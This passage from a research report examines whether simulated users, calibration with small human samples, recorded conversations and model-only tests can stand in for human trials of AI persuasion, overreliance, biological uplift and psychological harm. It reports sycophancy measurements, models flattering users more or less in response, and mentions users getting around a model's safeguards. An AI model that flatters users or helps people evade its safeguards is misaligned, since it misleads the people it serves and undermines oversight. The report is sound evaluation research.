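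The average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator checked on one group may therefore be much less accurate for another.

Simulated users can also change how a conversation develops. In PRISM-X, an automated grader scored people 1.2 out of 10 for sycophancy and simulated users 3.4. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, and vice versa. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering. A developer using this simulation to find out whether a chatbot and a user would make each other more and more flattering would have got the wrong answer. The simulated conversations about emotional wellbeing were also far more alike than the real ones, which varied more than real conversations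 on any other topic.

### Disagreement with the assistant

Tests of sycophancy and overreliance depend on when users object. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took about 1,800 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Huang had models write the user's next message and compared it with what the user had actually written.

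| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Luna 6 (OpenAI) | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna, the study's main simulator, objected just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed. Counting some of Luna's "I meant ..." replies as objections narrows the gap between Luna and real users but doesn't close it. The Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, reacted to challenges about as strongly as people did, but they objected far too often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed. Huang tested them on only about 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

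Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16% of the time if the claim was judged correct and 58% if it was judged incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time. Luna was often correcting the belief it was supposed to hold. In a study of overreliance, it would make users appear much more alert to the assistant's errors than they are.

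Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced the effect of correctness on its objections from 41 percentage points to 31. Showing it real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall objection rate closer to theirs, but Luna still didn't distinguish challenges from endorsements.

These results are less firm than those of an experiment because the assistant's stance was not assigned at random, and language models labelled the stances, the objections and the correctness of the claims. The labelling model also caught only about 45% of disagreements in a separate public dataset. But it would have to miss objections unevenly to produce the whole difference between Luna and real users.

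### Whether newer models do better

The answer depends on what a simulation has to match.

| What has to match | Evidence on newer or larger models |
|---|---|
| Effects in experiments | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 reproduced more real effects than GPT-4, but also raised more false alarms |
| Division of a group's answers | Larger models scored higher, while more reasoning before answering did not help |
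| One person's change of view | Larger models mostly made smaller errors within a family, but not across families |
| Behaviour in conversation | More capable models were reliably more realistic only within OpenAI's GPT series |

The improvement is clearest for survey answers. In SimBench, models' scores correlated 0.94 with their results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship still holds, current models should predict how opinion divides much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

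Elsewhere, a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how closely it matches real people. Gemini 3 Flash predicted people's final views at least as accurately as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 (average errors of 0.64 and 0.68 points). In the customer-service tasks, GPT-5 scored 72.4 and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini 72.1. Luna's corrections suggest that knowledge that helps a model predict a survey may even hurt when the model has to play someone who doesn't know the answer.

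Models trained specifically to imitate people do not yet match them closely. In the customer-service study, four such models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models, although the four were also much smaller. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Centaur's answers still differed notably from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning.

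The large comparisons of treatment effects all used models from 2025 or earlier. Rerunning Cui and colleagues' study on current models would need no new participants, because the human results already exist. But a convincing test would also need experiments that nobody has published yet.

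## Combining a small human sample with many simulated responses

Statistical calibration uses a sample of real answers to correct the simulated ones, so a simulator can reduce the number of people a study needs even if it is inaccurate. If a few assumptions hold, the corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the simulator is, but a poor one saves few participants or none.

### How the correction works

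Suppose researchers want to know how much people support a policy, on a scale of 0 to 100, after reading a chatbot's message.

1. They show the message to n people and record each person's answer, Y.
2. They give a language model the same people's characteristics and record the answer it predicts for each person, f.
3. They have the model predict answers for N more people from the same population, whom they don't question.
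4. They average the N predictions.
5. They add the average of Y − f among the first n people, which corrects for the model's average error.

The estimate is therefore

mean of f over N + mean of (Y − f) over n

This is the basic estimator in prediction-powered inference. Suppose the model's predictions average 58 for 10,000 people who were not surveyed and 57 for 100 people who were, and the real answers of those 100 average 51. The model overestimates support by 6 points among the people surveyed, so the estimate is 58 − 6 = 52.

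The 100 real answers alone would have given an estimate of 51. The calibrated estimate is a point higher because the model predicts slightly less support among the 100 than among the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to be a little less supportive than the population. The size of the model's average error doesn't affect the estimate, which would still be 52 if the model had overestimated everyone's support by 30 points.

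A one-point adjustment is too large if the predictions are only loosely related to people's real answers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the simulated part a weight, λ:

mean of Y over n + λ × (mean of f over N − mean of f over n)

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 51.5. The variance of the tuned estimator is

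λ²σ_f²/N + Var(Y − λf)/n

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions. The best λ is the one that makes this variance as small as possible, which is ρ(σ/σ_f) × N/(n + N). Here σ is the standard deviation of the real answers, and ρ is the correlation between a person's real answer and the predicted one. With this λ, the variance becomes

(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

Human answers alone give a variance of σ²/n, so when N is much larger than n, calibration reduces the number of people needed by a fraction ρ². The table applies this to a trial that would need 1,600 people per arm without calibration.

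| Correlation (ρ) | Participants saved with the best λ | People per arm with the best λ | People per arm with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1,456 | 2,240 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 576 | 640 |

The last column assumes that real and predicted answers have equal variance. In that case, the basic estimator needs more people than a study without a simulator whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

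Adding more simulated people soon helps very little. With ten predictions for every participant, N/(n + N) is 0.91, so the researchers already get 91% of the greatest possible saving.

### Correlation between people, not between studies

The formula uses the correlation between individual people's real and predicted answers within a study. The correlations researchers usually quote for simulations, such as the 0.85 and 0.5 in the previous section, are between studies, so the 72% saving that the formula gives for 0.85 is not a valid estimate.

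A simulator that predicted every group's average perfectly, but gave everyone in a group the same answer, would have a correlation of 1 between studies but would not reduce the number of human participants a study needs. This is a practical problem because simulated people tend to be too alike. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, asked a model which of about 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and it predicted that none of them would. They got more varied predictions by showing the model two defendants at a time and asking which was more likely to reoffend.

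Better models can raise the correlation between simulated and human answers only so far. Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. If people's answers on two occasions have a correlation of 0.7, and the changes between them are random, even a perfect simulator could not reduce the number of human participants needed by more than 70%.

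### Estimating a treatment effect

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes combining human participants, as the standard of truth, with model predictions that may or may not be informative. To estimate a treatment effect, researchers calibrate the average in each arm and subtract one from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives variance formulas for several versions. Each formula divides the variance of the prediction errors in an arm by the number of real participants in that arm, so both arms need real participants.

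Researchers therefore can't use calibration to learn the effect of a new condition without exposing anyone to it. They could measure the simulator's error in the control group and assume it is the same in the treatment group, but the two errors may differ. In the earlier example, average support was 52 with a chatbot and 50 without, while the simulator predicted 53 and 49. Correcting both predictions by the control group's error gives 54 and 50, so the estimated effect is still 4 points instead of 2.

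Calibration removes any error in the simulated effect, including error caused by user drift, so a simulator's usefulness then depends on how well it predicts differences between people. A simulator that can't do this won't reduce the number of human participants needed, even if it gets the average effect exactly right. In the climate-message study by Li and Ji, calibration could have corrected the models' poor estimates of treatment effects while using their better predictions of individual answers. But simple regressions predicted those answers at least as well, so researchers may get much of the same benefit without a language model.

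### Savings in practice

Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as informative as 11,275 human decisions at most, so the predictions increased the effective sample size by up to 13%. With that gain, researchers could have matched the precision of 10,000 human decisions alone while collecting about 11% fewer. By the variance formula, the gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between real and predicted decisions.

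Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested calibration with 100 human answers to each of three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced them. With the tuned correction, the error was 3% to 5%. Almost all of this accuracy came from the human answers, since the predictions raised the effective sample size by only 1% to 14%. The gain was largest on the diet question, when the model had a description of each person's habits based on earlier answers. With λ fixed at 1 instead of tuned, the effective sample size fell by 14% to 73%.

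These were small models, including GPT-4o mini, and better ones may save more. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* that larger models predicted people's answers more accurately and gave more precise estimates.

They also used a method that needs no extra simulated people. A model predicts how each participant would answer in each arm, and the researchers adjust for chance differences between the arms in those predictions. In survey experiments cut down to 75 participants, this gave the same precision as the standard method with up to 20% fewer people. But with samples of up to 200, the advantage over ordinary adjustment for participants' characteristics shrank to 2% or 3%. With more real data, researchers can learn from the participants how age or ideology relates to the outcome, so the model's predictions add less.

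Adjusting for an earlier score can leave even less for a model to explain. Lowe and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's predictions in a trial of an algebra course with 19,053 students, who had taken a similar test beforehand. The effective sample size rose by 3%. There was no gain in the study of defendants. The predictions helped much more in a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. The model compared the papers' titles and abstracts, which ordinary adjustment can't easily use, and the effective sample size rose by nearly 50% for papers in *Science*.

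The success with abstracts suggests a use in persuasion trials. Participants could explain their opinion in their own words before the conversation, and a model could use the explanation to predict their final rating. Researchers would have to leave out anything written during the conversation, because the chatbot may already have influenced it.

Studies that compare many conditions often have too few people in each to estimate the simulator's errors well. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use all the other conditions to learn how predictions relate to human answers, then make the final correction with human answers from the condition they are estimating. They prove that in large samples this improves on the tuned estimator only if the relationship is curved, for instance if a model understates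 extreme answers more than moderate ones. In their main application, people judged how much chatbots' answers to election questions differed when the user's background changed. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for judgments of text than for surveys and experiments, because people's judgments of text are less noisy.

### What breaks the assumptions

Calibration assumes that the n people are a random sample of the population the researchers want to describe. Paid online volunteers usually aren't. Suppose a simulator overestimates support by 6 points among volunteers and by 10 among everyone else. If the researchers question only volunteers and subtract those 6 points from the predictions for everyone else, their estimate will be 4 points too high. A larger N would make the estimate look more precise without reducing this error.

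If researchers know how the human sample differs from the population, they can give more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of this method that remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is correct. But weighting can't replace people who are missing altogether. If users in severe distress never join a study, researchers can't use it to measure the simulator's errors for them.

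The simulator must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it. If researchers train a model on the 100 real answers and it memorises them, its average error for those 100 people is zero. The correction is then zero too, and the basic estimate is just the uncorrected average for the other 10,000. Researchers can avoid this by training the model on some people's answers and calculating the correction from others'. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of human answers, using most of them for the correction worked best.

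A model's original training may also have included old data. The papers in the citation trial dated from 2007, so Lowe and colleagues checked whether the model might have memorised their citation counts. Its scores for qualities such as writing and contribution improved the estimate more than its direct predictions of citations did, which is some evidence against memorisation but doesn't rule it out. New safety trials mostly avoid the problem because their results don't exist when the model is trained. It doesn't matter if the model was trained on the questionnaire, as long as it wasn't trained on these people's answers.

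Researchers must also produce both sets of predictions in the same way. If the developer updates the model after it has simulated the n people but before it simulates the other N, the correction applies to the wrong model. The same problem arises if researchers give the model the n people's starting opinions but only the others' age and education. This matters for persuasion, because the models that Pohl and colleagues tested needed people's starting views to predict their final ones. The N "simulated" people would then have to be real people who had at least answered a first survey.

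Even when every assumption holds, a small human sample can give a poor estimate of the error in the simulated responses. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough real answers to estimate that error well would be just as happy using those answers alone. Many probably would if adding simulated responses saved them around 10%.

### Which safety questions could benefit

None of the savings above come from trials of AI persuasion, overreliance, uplift or psychological harm, so the judgments below are inferences from the formula and from results on other topics.

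Opinion surveys and short persuasion studies are the most suitable for this method because researchers can recruit people for both arms, the outcome is an answer to a question, and the model can predict that answer from information collected beforehand. But persuasion trials already adjust for people's first ratings, so the predictions help only if they correlate with the variation that remains. These trials are also quick, so calibration would mainly save money.

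For overreliance, a simulator would have to predict which people accept which wrong answers. Its predictions might reflect that some errors are harder to spot than others. However, simulated users often correct errors that real users miss, so the correlation between simulated and human responses could be low. Calibration would prevent this from biasing the estimate, but the simulated responses would then save few participants.

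Studies of loneliness have the same problem as the algebra trial, because people's loneliness at the start probably predicts much of their loneliness at the end. Calibration also doesn't shorten the month or year that participants spend with the chatbot.

Laboratory uplift trials would benefit most from needing fewer people, since participants are expensive and hard to recruit. But a model has little basis for predicting which novices will contaminate a cell culture. Even if its predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with actual results, which seems optimistic, the required sample would shrink by only 9%, and each remaining participant would still need eight weeks in the laboratory.

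Calibration is almost useless for rare harms. In the earlier example, a chatbot doubles the rate of psychotic episodes from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Even if a simulator flagged everyone who would have an episode, and only 1% of people in total, its flags would correlate with the real outcome at only about 0.10 in the control group and 0.14 in the treatment group, because nearly everyone it flagged would stay well.

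| Trial | People per arm without calibration | Assumed correlation | People per arm with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, effect of 0.1 standard deviations, adjusted for first ratings | 576 | 0.3 | 524 |
| Laboratory success rising from 6.6% to 13.2% | 320 | 0.3 | 291 |
| Psychotic episodes rising from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 0.10 and 0.14 | 236,000 |

A small human sample can't show how good such a simulator is. A control group of 1,000 would contain no episodes about nine times in ten. In those cases, the observed correlation would be undefined, the tuned estimator would give the predictions no weight, and the estimated rate of harm would be zero.

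## Pilot simulations, recorded conversations and other substitutes

Calibration requires real participants in every arm of a trial and usually doesn't reduce the number needed by much. Researchers may reduce it more before the trial starts, by correcting a faulty questionnaire, dropping conditions that aren't worth testing, or finding that they don't need the trial. To do this, they can use simulated participants, records of people in earlier studies, or tests of the model alone.

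### Finding faults in a study's design

*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses simulated participants to look for faults in a draft study, not to predict its results. The researcher submits the questions, the instructions and a description of the target population. The tool has a model write biographies for 50 simulated people without showing it the study. Each simulated person answers the questions one at a time, and the tool records the model's reasoning before each answer. Another component then searches the reasoning for errors in the study's design and for things the researcher could have asked but didn't. The researcher decides which criticisms to accept, and the tool revises the draft.

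One draft survey asked people how often in the past 30 days they had come across online content made or altered with AI. A simulated person who knew little about AI reasoned that they would be bad at spotting such content, and answered "rarely". Another who knew a lot about AI reasoned that they would notice more of it, and answered "often". Answers to the question therefore depend both on how much AI content people see and on how well they recognise it. The revised version asks about content that people believed was made with AI.

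Simulated answers don't have to be realistic to reveal faults in a study's design. If they show that a question has several incompatible readings, the researcher can confirm the fault by rereading the question. Most objections to simulated participants therefore don't apply to this use. But a simulation that reveals no faults is not evidence that the design is sound.

Hazra and colleagues compared the tool's criticisms with those from human pilots and from a model that saw only the design. The tool produced more and better new criticisms for a similar or smaller budget. Twelve researchers who tried it on their own studies found it useful and time-saving. Neither result shows that the revised studies collect more accurate data. To test that, someone would have to run the original and revised versions on people and compare the results.

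The tool could be most useful for long trials, where an ambiguous question about loneliness can waste a month of participants' and researchers' time. It is unlikely to show how hard a laboratory task is for real novices, because simulated novices know too much.

### Forecasting a study's results

Researchers need predictions to choose which conditions to test. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted the results of the 70 survey experiments described earlier at least as accurately as human forecasters did. *Nature* published a later version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

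In that version, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This is what one would expect if the model and the people make different mistakes. If both forecasts have error variance E and their errors have a correlation of c, the average of the two has an error variance of

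E(1 + c)/2

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated (c = 0), removes only a fifth of it when c = 0.6, and removes none when c = 1. Shared errors are a danger in safety research. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, for example, superforecasters and virologists both overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory, so averaging their forecasts could not have cancelled the error.

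GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This doesn't affect how conditions rank, and if the exaggeration is about the same in the new study, researchers can halve the predictions before using them to choose a sample size.

Predicting how people behave outside a survey is harder. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, with particular difficulty on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This percentage needs a baseline, because if 75% of the experiments had the same kind of result, always guessing that result would score 75%.

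*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that training models on past experiments makes their simulations more accurate, and proposes using such models to screen hypotheses. That should help most when the new conditions resemble those in the training experiments.

### What a screen saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot and wants to know whether any of them makes people lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation. Testing every version against one control group takes 21 arms of 1,600 people, or 33,600 in total. If the developer tests only the five versions that look most harmful in a simulation, the trial needs six arms and 9,600 people, which is 24,000 fewer.

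Suppose that four of the 20 versions are harmful and the simulation misses 30% of harmful versions. On average, 1.2 harmful versions go untested, and if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one goes untested is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The screen is much better than picking five versions at random, which would leave three of the four harmful ones untested on average. But researchers can't detect the misses from the trial, because it collects no data on the discarded versions.

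A missed harm usually costs far more than a wasted arm. The developer pays for a wasted arm once, and learns that the version is probably safe. A harmful version that nobody tested can reach every user and stay in use until someone notices the harm, which may take years if the harm is slow or rare. If q is the chance that a version is harmful, w is the trial's power, H is the cost of releasing a harmful version and C is the cost of an arm, then testing is worthwhile when

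q × w × H > C

If an arm costs $20,000 and releasing a harmful version costs $2 million (both figures are invented), testing a version with 80% power is worthwhile whenever q, the probability that it is harmful, exceeds 1.25%. The 15 discarded versions include 1.2 harmful ones on average, so q is 8% for each, and at these costs the developer should have tested all 20 versions.

The answer is different if the developer releases only versions that have passed a human trial. A harmful version that the screen discards then never reaches anyone, and the developer loses at most a good product. This protection is missing when other people can use what the screen discards. If the 20 conditions are persuasion tactics, for example, a propagandist can still use one that was left out of the trial.

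Researchers can estimate how often a screen misses harm by adding a few randomly chosen discards to each trial. If 8% of discards are harmful (q = 8%) and each trial includes two discards, they would test a harmful one about once every six trials, so a good estimate would take a long time.

The screen may also miss harm to particular groups. Bickley reports that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. He also describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID. A model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most damaging ones from a list. Safety researchers could use the same ability to decide which messages to test first.

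### Reanalysing the laboratory trial

Recorded data contain the words and choices of real people, which simulations lack. SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the Active Site trial shows how much an old record can add. It covers the molecular cloning task, in which participants first had to choose the right materials and a compatible method on a computer before doing anything by hand.

In the AI group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials, and the original paper coded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, so they checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

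| What happened in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination of materials | 27 |
| Used the right combination with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded in the laboratory, and 12 of them, or 41%, did. The original coding would have given 12 of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed by hand anyway. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on so few people, with an interval from about 24% to 59%.

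If all 60 had used a workable combination and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. Bad choices may have halved the success rate, although most people with a workable plan still failed. Researchers would need to do the same calculation for the control group, 18% of whom succeeded without AI, to know how much the models' mistakes reduced uplift.

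The recount also helps plan a repeat. Even if better advice raised success at cloning to 32% while the control group stayed at 18%, detecting the difference would take about 150 people per arm, twice as many as in 2025.

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models. The newer models avoided several serious mistakes that the older ones made. The older models also performed much worse with poorly written prompts, which matters because novices often don't know what information to give a model. Choosing materials suits this comparison because the right answer is known and researchers can score the advice without laboratory work.

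### What replaying old prompts cannot show

Replay means sending a new model the prompts that people wrote to an old one, then scoring the new replies. A person's first prompt makes a fair test because they wrote it before seeing any reply, but their later prompts depend on what the old model wrote.

Suppose that in a recorded conversation, the old model recommended the wrong option and the participant then asked how to use it. If the new model recommends the right option, the participant's question no longer fits, and nobody knows what they would have written instead. Researchers can keep the old model's replies in the transcript and ask the new model only for the next one. This shows whether the new model can correct the old model's mistake partway through a conversation, but the new model's own conversations would have gone differently from the start.

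Replay also can't show whether people would have believed the new advice, understood it or carried it out correctly. In the cloning task, perfect advice could have led to anywhere from 12 to about 25 successes, or more if it had also encouraged some of the 17 people who never requested materials. Replay is more informative when the new model does badly. If it gives the same wrong advice in reply to the same prompts, there is little reason to expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift.

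Replaying a recorded conversation once may not be enough, even with the same model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that a model can respond differently to identical prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

Recorded questions can also reveal bad advice on subjects that nobody has studied in a trial. Researchers at Google and University College London searched 2 billion posts in online support communities and found 4 million questions about privacy, safety and security. From these they built HelpBench, a set of 450 questions with experts' criteria for a good answer. The 18 models they tested met about 82% of the criteria on average. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* (2026) reports that most models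 explained how to remove spyware from a phone without warning that removing it suddenly could alert an abuser. A developer can correct that advice without waiting for a trial. However, the researchers rewrote the questions with AI help, so the wording may differ from what people would type. The test also doesn't measure what people would do with the answers.

Recorded conversations leave out people who never used the system. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reuses transcripts from two wellbeing studies to check whether an AI agent for guided reflection followed its instructions. The paper has transcripts from 185 of the 222 people assigned to the agent, and most of the others dropped out before the first activity. If people in distress were more likely to drop out, the transcripts contain too few of them.

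### Testing the model alone

Tests of the model alone are the cheapest substitute, and developers can use them to decide which models need an uplift trial. If a model fails every component of a task, it can give little correct advice, and a trial would almost certainly find no uplift.

Failing a task is evidence that a model lacks the ability only if the model attempted the task. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model refused so many of the tasks in one set that its remaining answers were hard to interpret. Sometimes it refused and then gave a partly correct answer. A developer who counted every refusal as a failure might skip a trial of a model that would help anyone who got around its safeguards.

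Passing tests is weak evidence that a model will help the people who use it. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people worked through medical scenarios. The models do very well on tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on other sources. Participants often didn't know what information the models needed, and the replies mixed good and bad recommendations.

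A model can do well on a biology test whether or not it helps novices. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices with o3 and similar models did not do significantly better in the Active Site laboratory study, but they did much better in the study of computer-based tasks.

A gate saves trials only if some models fail it. Suppose one in five new models would give novices real uplift. If all of these pass and half of the other models fail, the gate saves trials on 40% of models, and the chance of uplift rises from 20% among all models to 33% among those that pass. Once every model passes, the chance among those that pass is still 20%.

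Some biology tests have reached that point. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored above the human experts on all four of SecureBio's question sets. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was only 52%, so that test can still measure improvement in the next model. But an expert-level threshold no longer separates models that need a trial from models that don't. Raising the threshold would fix this only if researchers knew which score corresponds to real uplift, and they can learn that only from trials such as the regular ones METR proposes.

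FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a US government testing centre. Models typically get about 50% right, and the best about 67%. A researcher at Scale said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. The test can't measure that, because no novice takes part, but it could help researchers decide whether a trial on chemical tasks is worth running.

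OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from routine laboratory work, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. These tasks are closer to the help a novice needs than exam questions are. But a model can interpret an image only if the novice uploads it, and many participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded any.

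A bad result on a test for a harmful behaviour such as flattery is enough to hold back a release, but a good result doesn't show that the model is safe for lonely or distressed users.

### Matching substitutes to questions

Screening is most promising for persuasion, where trials often compare many conditions and researchers have a lot of human data to check predictions against. It is riskier for overreliance, because simulated users often correct errors that real users accept. Researchers can still test the model alone to measure its accuracy and find realistic errors to plant in an overreliance trial.

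The table shows the most that each substitute seems able to do for a trial. Pilot simulations can also reveal unclear wording in any study's questionnaire.

| Question | Pilot simulation | Recorded data | Test of the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shrinks it, by reducing the number of conditions | Improves its design, by suggesting tactics to test | Improves its design, by finding false claims and manipulative cues |
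| Overreliance | Improves its design, by finding unclear questions | Improves its design, by showing which errors people meet in real use | Improves its design, by measuring the model's accuracy |
| Uplift for misuse | Does not help to predict laboratory success | Improves its design, by showing where novices fail | Replaces it if the model fails every component task |
| Common psychological harm | Improves its design, by finding unclear questions | Improves its design, by showing how people use the chatbot | Replaces it only when the behaviour is bad enough to fix at once |
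| Rare, severe harm | Does not help to estimate how often it happens | Replaces a trial that would be unethical, but with weaker evidence of cause | Replaces it for finding dangerous replies, not for measuring their effects |
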